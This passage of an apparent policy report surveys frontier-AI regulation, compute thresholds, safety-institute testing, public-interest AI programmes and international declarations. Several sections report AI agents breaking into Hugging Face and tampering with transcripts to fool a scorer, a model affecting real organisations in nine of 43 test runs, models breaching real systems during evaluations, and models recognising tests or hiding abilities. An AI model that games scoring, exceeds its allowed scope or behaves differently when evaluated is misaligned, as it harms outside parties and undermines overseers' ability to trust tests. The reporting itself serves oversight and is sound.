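| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to be those above 10^25 training operations | Notify the European Commission of the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents | European AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
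| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | State Attorney General, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two lines as California | Much as in California, plus registration, and incident reports within 72 hours | A new state office and the Attorney General, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | From 1 January 2027 |
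| Companies' own frameworks | The company that writes them | Whatever the company promises | Nobody outside the company, unless a law makes the promises binding | Varies |

The EU's duties go furthest. A provider has to evaluate its model, including through simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks. It also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Office can demand documents, run its own tests and, as a last resort, have the model taken off the European market. Providers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

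The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, provides details on risk assessment that the Act leaves out. Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have the same legal duties and must convince the Office in some other way that they meet them. When the Commission announced the first signatories in August 2025, Meta had refused to sign and xAI had accepted only the safety chapter.

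Under the Code, the AI Office receives the full reports and the public gets summaries at most. California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a developer for breaking its published promises, but the law gives it no power to stop a release.

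The break-in at Hugging Face may not count as a "critical safety incident" in California. Most of the definition requires death, injury or an actual catastrophe. One part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tampering with transcripts might qualify. But the agents were trying to fool a scoring program during a hacking test, and a developer could argue that this falls short. A company whose agents break into another company may therefore have to decide for itself whether it must report the break-in to the state.

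New York's law is called the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, although nearly all of it concerns catastrophic risk. The bill the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had it amended to resemble California's law, which removed the ban. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office in charge, DIGIT, will also collect quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and recommend changes to the law. It got its first full-time employee in September 2026. The registration portal opened on 10 November, and the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit a week later, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

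Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so New Yorkers won't be able to read them. One argument for the exemption is that a detailed account of how a model helped with an attack could help the next attacker. Other states might still use the reports. Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. New York may soon have more states to share with, as Illinois has a law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

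The federal government may challenge any of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

### Promises that companies write themselves

Company frameworks came before the laws. In most of them, the developer names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which a model would pose it. The developer tests each new model against that level and promises stronger safeguards if the model reaches it. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy.

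The obvious weakness is that the company can rewrite its promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two of the company's thresholds since the previous report six months earlier, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Changing a threshold doesn't necessarily weaken it, and a bad threshold should be changed. Still, few people would trust a company's assessment of itself if it revised the standards between assessments.

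In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute over Anthropic's safety commitments. The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that risks were under control, and had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that doesn't bind it on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility and pointed to sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as supporting SB 53.

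As Calvin's complaint shows, California's approach gives a company a reason to promise less in its enforceable framework, because the state can fine the company for breaking it. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would remedy this. The EU's Code comes closer to setting one than California's or New York's law does.

### What the compute threshold measures

California's and New York's laws and the EU's presumption all depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A good estimate needs only two figures:

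training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

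Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly twice the EU's threshold of 10^25 and less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. The developer would have systemic-risk duties for this model under EU law but no duties for it under SB 53.

The next table adds two more invented models. The "sparse" one has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves computing power.

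| Invented model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's line? | Above California's line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 200 billion | 15 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Sparse | 50 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Large | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The sparse model might well be as capable as the medium one, which suggests that compute is a weak proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, so that it gains abilities that someone else paid to develop. Training data also matters, since a modest model trained on virus genetics may be more worrying than a huge one trained on novels. Models now also perform better when they have more time to reason or better tools, neither of which is counted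 in training compute.

Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents at OpenAI reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. Part of the danger came from the number of agents and the connection between them, which training compute doesn't measure.

Lawmakers use training compute anyway because the alternatives are worse when they need a measure. A developer knows its compute before training starts, whereas a model's abilities only become clear later and people disagree about them. The threshold also spares universities and small firms, which can't afford training runs of this size. It works tolerably for choosing which developers to question, as long as nobody treats it as proof of whether a model is dangerous. To allow for errors, the EU lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and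 lets the provider of a model above it argue that the model isn't one.

### How an institute tests a model

AI safety institutes do much of the questioning. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which had "safety" in their names until 2025. The institutes test models for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards that developers add. They usually depend on developers for access, and Schwab and colleagues found that such bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied can rarely act on what they discover. Private organisations such as METR do similar work and tend to publish more about their methods.

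At the start of an evaluation, the testers and the developer negotiate which version of the model the testers will see, whether its safeguards will be on, what internal information the testers will get, and who may cut what from the report. The testers then choose a danger and turn it into tasks with results they can score. Whether a model could help hackers, for example, is too vague a question to score, so they might test whether it can retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network.

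AISI set Anthropic's Mythos 5 a challenge of this sort in the summer of 2026. It ran the test 43 times, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The safeguards against cyber misuse were off, which is normal when testers want to know what a model can do at worst. AISI also left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35 percent.

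Someone then has to read the transcripts, because the model may have scored high by finding a shortcut or low because the task was broken, as some of OpenAI's tasks were. Finally, the testers work out what the results mean outside the test, show the developer a draft and publish what they can. METR tried this on a larger scale in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

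If every institute tests differently, a developer can't tell whether a model that did well in London would do well in Tokyo. The institutes' international network now works on this problem. UK AISI (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

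The new name is clumsy but accurate. The network compares methods and records what its members agree on, most recently in NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026), a guide to the automated testing of language models. It doesn't license models or decide whether they are safe. Small institutes that can't afford to develop everything themselves may benefit most. Members also have other motives for taking part. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in February that CAISI would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

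### Why a passed test doesn't establish safety

Critics of this testing object that it can reveal dangers but can't rule them out, and a simple calculation supports them. If a model never misbehaves in 3,000 test runs, testers can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in a thousand runs, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of runs. If people give the model a million tasks a day, that still allows for up to a thousand incidents daily. The calculation also holds only if the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

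That last assumption is doubtful, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would. In its August report, Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment and adds that models may be better at hiding abilities than the company believes.

Tests also become too easy as models improve. When METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before its release in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic. In a November update for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

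Developers don't always know what happened in their own tests, either. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were mistakenly connected to it. The search had missed some transcripts, and a fourth case, from January, went unnoticed until August, when staff found it while collecting material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to look and publishing the result.

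Since no single test is enough, Anthropic's August report combines test results with arguments about training, monitoring and past experience. Its section on misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend, makes eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without the company knowing. The report concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating was "very low" six months earlier.

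METR checked this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

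The model's limited ability is uncomfortable support for Anthropic's conclusion that the risk is low, because this reason weakens with each new model. The risk may stay low if it is low because the safeguards work. But if it is low because the model isn't capable enough, a report that used the same methods a year later could wrongly reach the same conclusion, and people might not notice.

The October review was quite light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed no conclusions. Examples found only in the internal version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

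METR had far more access for a later review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again concluded that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might have helped competitors. The public therefore had to take more on trust than before, and giving reviewers more access may generally mean that they can publish less of what they see.

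Defenders of testing can fairly compare AI to aircraft, up to a point. Nobody proves an aircraft safe either, and regulators accept good evidence and keep monitoring it in service. Experience also counts as evidence with AI. In March, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, carried a very low risk of sabotage, partly because people had used it for weeks without a major incident. But that evidence doesn't exist when someone has to decide whether to release a model. The comparison is also limited because aircraft regulators understand why planes fly and can ground them.

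Outside review has some effect even without such powers. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. Tests that find problems are also very useful. Anthropic learned more about Mythos 5 from AISI's nine bad runs than it would have from another clean result.

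The objection applies most strongly to testing a model only once, just before release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI, and the main model involved was an internal one, so a check before release would have come too late. METR (2026) now favours periodic assessments of a whole company, including the models it uses only internally. California's summaries of internal risk are a modest step in that direction, though developers write the summaries themselves.

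## Public interest and AI for good: uses, access and public control

A frontier model can pass every safety test and still be of no use to the public. The public-interest aim covers use (people should apply AI to social goals), access (many people and countries should share its benefits and computing power) and control (the public should have a say in the technology, or own part of it). A programme can achieve one of these without the others. If a company gives rural clinics free software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays, that is a good use of AI, but clinics without a reliable connection can't run it, and the company could start charging the following year. If a government rents out computer chips at half price to anyone who applies, it improves access, but the chips might go to a gambling firm and serve no social goal. Public control doesn't guarantee a good use either, because residents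 who vote on how to use a city-owned model might choose to issue more parking fines.

The word "democratise" makes it easy to confuse access to AI with control over it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used the word at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, whose declaration promotes both wide access and social good. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that he spoke of deploying AI at scale and making it accessible to all. Cheap access is worth having, but it makes people customers of AI without giving them control over it.

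*Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, divides the field differently, into efforts to help universities and charities build their own AI, "solve" social problems with AI, and make existing systems less biased. The last of these belongs to responsible AI. The paper also observes that public institutions often copy industry, for example by training large language models for European languages. Public ownership gives the public some control over such systems but doesn't make them useful.

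### Five criteria for public-interest AI

Theresa Züger and Hadi Asghari, who work at an internet research institute in Berlin, proposed five criteria for judging whether an AI system serves the public interest. They took the criteria from political philosophy and law.

1. Public justification: whoever wants the system must explain to the public what problem it solves and why it beats the alternatives. Profit or novelty isn't enough.
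2. Equality: the system should serve equality and human rights, or at least not undermine them. Equal error rates don't settle this, because a system can treat all groups alike and still give more power to people who already have plenty.
3. Deliberation: the people it affects should take part in designing it, including those it affects only indirectly.
4. Technical safeguards: the system must be accurate and secure, and it must protect personal data.
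5. Openness to validation: outsiders must be able to check the system and its results, and to reach somebody who can change it or switch it off.

Many of the requirements of responsible AI and product safety are also conditions for serving the public. Deliberation is the most distinctive criterion, and the most debatable. Züger and Asghari think that even skilled and diverse developers can't determine the public interest without public discussion. This seems too strong, because a flood warning that gets people out of their houses in time serves the public even if there was no public discussion about it.

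Their own example of success, UNICEF's Project Connect, raises the same doubt. The project searches satellite images for buildings that look like schools, so that governments know which schools still need the internet. It had located 23,100 schools in eight countries when they examined it. They approved of the project but couldn't easily tell whether the people it affected had any meaningful part in it.

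The criteria also leave out scale. A project could meet all five and help two hundred people.

### A fraud detector that saves money

Fraud detection is a harder case than finding schools, because it benefits taxpayers but harms people who are wrongly accused. Suppose an agency pays benefits to 100,000 families, and 2,000 of their claims contain errors or fraud. The agency's software catches 70 percent of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 3 percent of the sound ones.

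| | Number | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims caught | 1,400 | €4.2 million recovered, at €3,000 each |
| Sound claims flagged | 2,940 | Nothing recovered |
| Investigations | 4,340 | €1.3 million spent, at €300 each |
| Net saving | | €2.9 million |

Saving €2.9 million is a real public justification. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that searched for benefit and tax fraud, because it violated the right to private life. Neither the judges nor the organisations that sued disputed that the government may look for fraud.

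However, two-thirds of the families under investigation have done nothing wrong. The harm to them depends mostly on what the agency does after the software flags them. If a caseworker reads the file and closes it, the family may never notice. If the agency stops payments before checking the case, some of these families won't be able to pay the rent.

The Dutch algorithm register followed a scandal over childcare benefits. From 2013, tax authority staff reviewed applications that got a high score from the authority's risk model, but they weren't shown why a score was high. Officials stopped many parents' payments and demanded back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over faults as small as a missing signature. Families lost homes and jobs. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

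By the criteria of Züger and Asghari, the system fails badly:

- The aim of preventing fraud was legitimate, but it couldn't justify treating a clerical mistake as fraud.
- The model's use of nationality as a risk factor violated equality. The Dutch data-protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.
- Parents had no part in designing the system.
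- A caseworker who can't see the reasons for a score can't catch the model's mistakes, so human review was a poor safeguard.
- Outsiders couldn't check the decisions either. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

Even a perfectly unbiased model would have prevented only some of the scandal's harm. Investigators also accused whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency that the parents used, and the courts accepted the demands for full repayment until 2019. This is an argument for Züger and Asghari's approach, which covers the purpose and the institution as well as the software.

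The scandal also shows that the saving in the table leaves out compensation. The Dutch government later offered at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. At that rate, compensating 97 of the 2,940 wrongly flagged families would use up the invented agency's entire saving. Officials who count only recovered money will therefore tend to approve systems they would reject on a fuller accounting.

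The criteria set no limit on how many wrong accusations are acceptable, and every fraud investigation makes some. Züger and Asghari leave this to deliberation. But people can deliberate carefully and still get it wrong, or outvote the minority who will bear the consequences. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* therefore argues that people also need ways to challenge decisions collectively, outside voting and deliberation. The Dutch parents mostly appealed one by one, and neither the parent nor the judge in an individual appeal learns from it that thousands of others have the same complaint.

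### What the programmes pay for

Most public-interest programmes deal with use and access much more than with control. The table lists the amounts that governments and donors announced. These aren't comparable, since some are budgets, some are pledges and one is only a request.

| Programme | Money | Who it is for | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU | Contributions from the ITU, governments and sponsors | Officials, companies, start-ups and researchers | Participants, training and projects |
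| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion over five years, nearly half of it for computing | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | Chips, users and models |
| Current AI | $400 million pledged in 2025, with a target of $2.5 billion over five years | Developers of open data and tools | Grants and projects |
| Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer | £225 million | Mainly researchers | Computing capacity and projects |
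| US National AI Research Resource pilot | Federal computing time and company donations | Researchers and teachers | Projects and users |
| Proposed UN fund | $1–3 billion sought | The least equipped countries first | Nothing yet |

None of the five running programmes seems to have published an independent evaluation of whether it left the public better off. This doesn't mean they have failed, and some are too new to judge, but a government that wants to copy one has very little evidence to go on.

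The ITU started AI for Good in 2017 and runs it with dozens of other UN bodies. It is best known for a yearly summit in Geneva. In a message to the 2024 summit, published in United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2024), António Guterres said that AI could bring schooling and health care to remote areas, help farmers and give early warning of disasters. These are hopes for AI in general, and a conference can only contribute to them indirectly. For example, a health ministry might buy a tool from a supplier it met at the summit, but attendance figures would not show whether the tool was useful.

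India's programme is easier to assess in terms of the access it provides. By 2025 it offered more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models, at an average of about 65 rupees an hour each. A team that rents eight GPUs around the clock for thirty days would pay 374,400 rupees (8 GPUs × 720 hours × 65 rupees), or a little over $4,000. Many groups that want to adapt an existing model to a language such as Marathi can afford that. The start-up Sarvam, one of the largest recipients, received access to 4,096 GPUs to build an Indian language model, and it released large models in February 2026.

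Sarvam's models are a concrete result of the programme, but their existence doesn't show how many Indians they help or whether Sarvam would have found the money elsewhere. The programme also gives the public little control, because private data-centre companies own the chips and the state pays up to 40 percent of the rent. In Britain, by contrast, public money bought Isambard-AI and a public university runs it.

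The American pilot, which began in 2024, combines public machines with donations, including $20 million in credits from Microsoft for its cloud service. These credits help researchers who have no other computing power. They also cost Microsoft less than their list price and train future customers to use its service.

Current AI, a foundation that France and its partners launched at the Paris summit in February 2025, tries to address public control more directly. It supports open data sets, open-source tools and ways for people to hold AI developers to account. Its founding backers include the French government, charitable foundations, Google and Salesforce. The foundation therefore needs to show that it would fund a project that hurt Google or Salesforce, even though these companies may sincerely want open alternatives to their own products.

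The money for computing may also be better spent on data. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on AI capacity just before the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel thinks that data has the highest value for reuse and attracts the least investment. Countries can adapt open models on rented computers if they have good local data. A data set of crop diseases in Malawi will still be useful when today's chips are obsolete, but funding it brings a minister less publicity than opening a data centre.

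### What a result would look like

There is good evidence on particular AI tools for social goals. A summary of UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* mentions documented benefits from narrow applications in health and agriculture.

Breast-cancer screening is one of the best-tested examples. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. Because the assignment was random, the software probably caused the difference.

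In Sweden, software that finds tumours is backed by surgeons, cancer drugs and a system for calling women back. In a district without them, the same software could find the same tumours without saving anyone. Guterres opened the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 by describing a mother in a rural clinic whose cancer AI catches in time. This may well happen in some clinics, but measuring how often would require following patients after the scan.

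### The UN fund that doesn't exist yet

The UN's proposed fund is meant for countries that can't pay for programmes like India's. An advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and Guterres set out the options in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would start with countries in the lowest tier and give them a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy and links to other countries. He estimates that $1–3 billion could move a group of them up a tier in two to four years.

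The amount is small. If the fund divided it equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, each would get $11 million to $33 million. That could pay for training, data and a modest computing centre, but not a frontier model, and the plan doesn't claim that it could.

Funding for public-interest AI is hard to find. Guterres suggests that large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions, which would yield $100–500 million on a trillion dollars of transactions. He compares the idea to the charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. However, governments require passengers to pay that charge, while a company could stop donating after a bad quarter.

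Donor governments were also cutting development aid sharply when Guterres warned in January 2026 that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse", as Franczak and Abrar (2026) recount in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*. A month later in New Delhi, he set the fund's target at $3 billion, according to UN Geneva (2026). In July he promised to send recommendations to the General Assembly "shortly", according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. The fund was still a proposal at Bridgetown in late November, allAfrica (2026) reports.

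Other announcements deserve similar caution. In his 2025 report, Guterres cites plans such as a $60 billion African fund and warns that several announcements came without clear sources of money. Even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from recent schemes. In October 2026, eight months after launching their AI 10 Billion Initiative, the African Development Bank and the UN's development agency were still working to take it "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026).

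The plan for the UN fund provides for better evaluation than most existing programmes do. Guterres recommends independent evaluations and an annual public report on changes in AI capacity and their effect on development. He also suggests paying countries when they reach agreed milestones, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. This would work well only with the right milestones. A health fund can count people on treatment, which is close to its goal. If an AI fund pays for a finished strategy and an installed computing cluster, a country can collect every payment without any benefit to its farmers or patients.

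### Does "AI for good" mostly sell AI?

Critics object that these programmes start with a product and then look for a problem to solve with it. A ministry that joins an AI programme will probably adopt AI, even where hiring nurses would have done more. The supplier gets a customer and good publicity. In Züger's *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (2024), the two professors warn that "public interest AI" could become a marketing label, because companies' need for profit conflicts with its aims.

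The programmes' supporters sometimes say things that strengthen the critics' case. Guterres told the New Delhi summit that spreading AI would also benefit the companies that build it. At Bridgetown, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread, especially in the Global South, needed to speed up. Smith may be right, but he would have good commercial reasons to say this even if he were wrong.

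The usual reply is that a country without access can neither benefit from AI nor govern it. The gap in access is large. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, gives the panel's figures: 28.8 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2 percent in the Global South. About two billion people were offline. (Guterres had put this at a third of humanity in July, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), but the panel's figure is 24 percent.)

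These numbers only partly support the claim about benefits. Someone who is offline can't use an AI tutor, but the panel cautions that adoption doesn't guarantee better outcomes. People without electricity or an internet connection need those before they need AI.

Officials who have never worked with AI systems will struggle to write sensible rules for them or to notice when a supplier exaggerates. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that every region should develop its own computing power and models and be able to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a meeting in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of GPUs to give every country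 a basic level of computing power.

But access clearly isn't enough for good government. OECD countries mostly have plenty of it, yet Boechat reports that only 39 percent require a risk assessment before public bodies deploy AI. So the reply is a good argument for funding local data, trained officials and people who can test a system before a ministry buys it. It is a much weaker argument for discounts on a foreign company's chatbot, which increase the number of users but not their ability to judge it.

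Governments can exercise some control over AI without owning computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that a country should be able to cut off an AI system in an emergency, and that this should be a condition of the sale. Her government could write that into a contract, but it would need a supplier willing to sign. A small country has a better chance of finding one if it can credibly threaten to use another model.

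## How international declarations combine and rank the aims

Mottley asked for her emergency switch at a summit on AI safety. The same summit called on governments and companies to pay for computing power in poorer countries, which few safety engineers would consider a safety measure. International declarations often combine the aims like this, and how they combine them affects what a government can claim to have done after signing.

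No court can enforce these declarations, so governments risk little by signing them. They are still useful evidence of governments' priorities, because diplomats argue over the wording. When "safety" appears in a title or is dropped from a text, some governments usually wanted that and others at least accepted it.

### Four ways to relate the aims

A declaration can list the aims, group them under one umbrella term, make one a precondition for another, or leave them to separate tracks.

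| Pattern | Invented example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List | "AI should be safe, fair and useful" | Which item gives way when two conflict |
| Umbrella | "Trustworthy AI means AI that is safe, fair and useful" | Which part a government has worked on when it claims to have trustworthy AI |
| Precondition | "AI must be safe, so that people will use it" | What happens if people use it anyway |
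| Separate tracks | "This agreement covers safety, and another will cover development" | Who deals with a problem that belongs to both |

Declarations rank the aims openly only when they make one a precondition for another, and that ranking is easy to misread. In the example, safety comes first in time, but the goal is for people to use AI. A minister who accepts this argument has little reason to pay for tests that don't affect adoption, such as tests of a model that a company uses only internally. Access can also be the precondition and safety the goal, as when a country needs skills and computing power before it can check a foreign model.

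A list of aims favours governments that want to choose among them, although it looks neutral. A government can sign up to seven aims, work on the two it prefers and truthfully report progress. An umbrella term lets it do this without saying which aims it chose. Umbrella terms also make it hard to tell what a text is about. LaCasse, for example, reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others agreed in late 2026 to ten principles, the Dumfries House Principles. The headline calls them safety pledges, while the article describes them as principles for "responsible development" and a human-centred approach.

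Separate tracks let specialists make more progress on a narrow subject. The COP31 climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, for example, had its own *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, whose signatories want AI that helps the climate and is sustainably powered, efficiently designed, transparently measured and available to all. They leave dangerous models to other meetings, which is reasonable at a climate conference. But a small country with two or three diplomats for all of technology can't follow every track.

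Most declarations mix these patterns. The classification below is based on what the drafters gave the most space, and other readers might classify some of the texts differently.

### From Bletchley to Paris, 2023 to 2025

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU in November 2023. The declaration opens with AI's benefits and lists fairness, bias, privacy and human rights among the issues to address. But the signatories agreed on a joint agenda only for safety risks, especially those from frontier models, and left most of the other issues to existing forums.

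The G7 had published its Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI a few days earlier. Most of the code's eleven actions concern testing, security and disclosure, but the ninth is to give priority to problems such as climate change, health and education. President Biden issued an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI in the same week, according to an account published at the time by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society.

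The United States used the same three adjectives in a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Of these texts, it most clearly groups many aims under one label. It defines safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that are also inclusive, explainable, respectful of privacy and human rights, and oriented to sustainable development, and it excludes military AI. This broad definition made it easy for every country to agree, but it also means that a government could cite AI lessons for farmers as progress on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a separate Chinese resolution on access, again without a vote, which called for helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

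In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", still listing safety first. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which China didn't join. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks of the kind California has since made compulsory.

The Paris summit of February 2025 moved further from safety. About sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against too much regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and had too little on national security.

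A campaign petition, *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, quotes the physicist Max Tegmark as saying that "it almost felt like they were trying to undo Bletchley". Tegmark also criticised the Paris statement for omitting safety. The statement does mention it, since the signatories wanted AI to be "safe" and "secure", along with open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and trustworthy. But Tegmark was right in substance, because governments had agreed at Bletchley to identify particular risks together, and in Paris they only listed safety among the qualities AI should have.

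The G7 took the same approach that June, when its leaders met in Canada and issued a statement called *AI for Prosperity*, mostly about getting governments and small firms to use more AI.

### The New Delhi list

India hosted the next summit in February 2026. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven pillars: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and growth and social good. The declaration lists them without ranking them or giving a rule for resolving conflicts between them.

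The New Delhi declaration doesn't use the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "rights". The closest pillar is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in well under a thousand words. Governments mostly "take note of" platforms and guidelines, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging something without promising to act on it.

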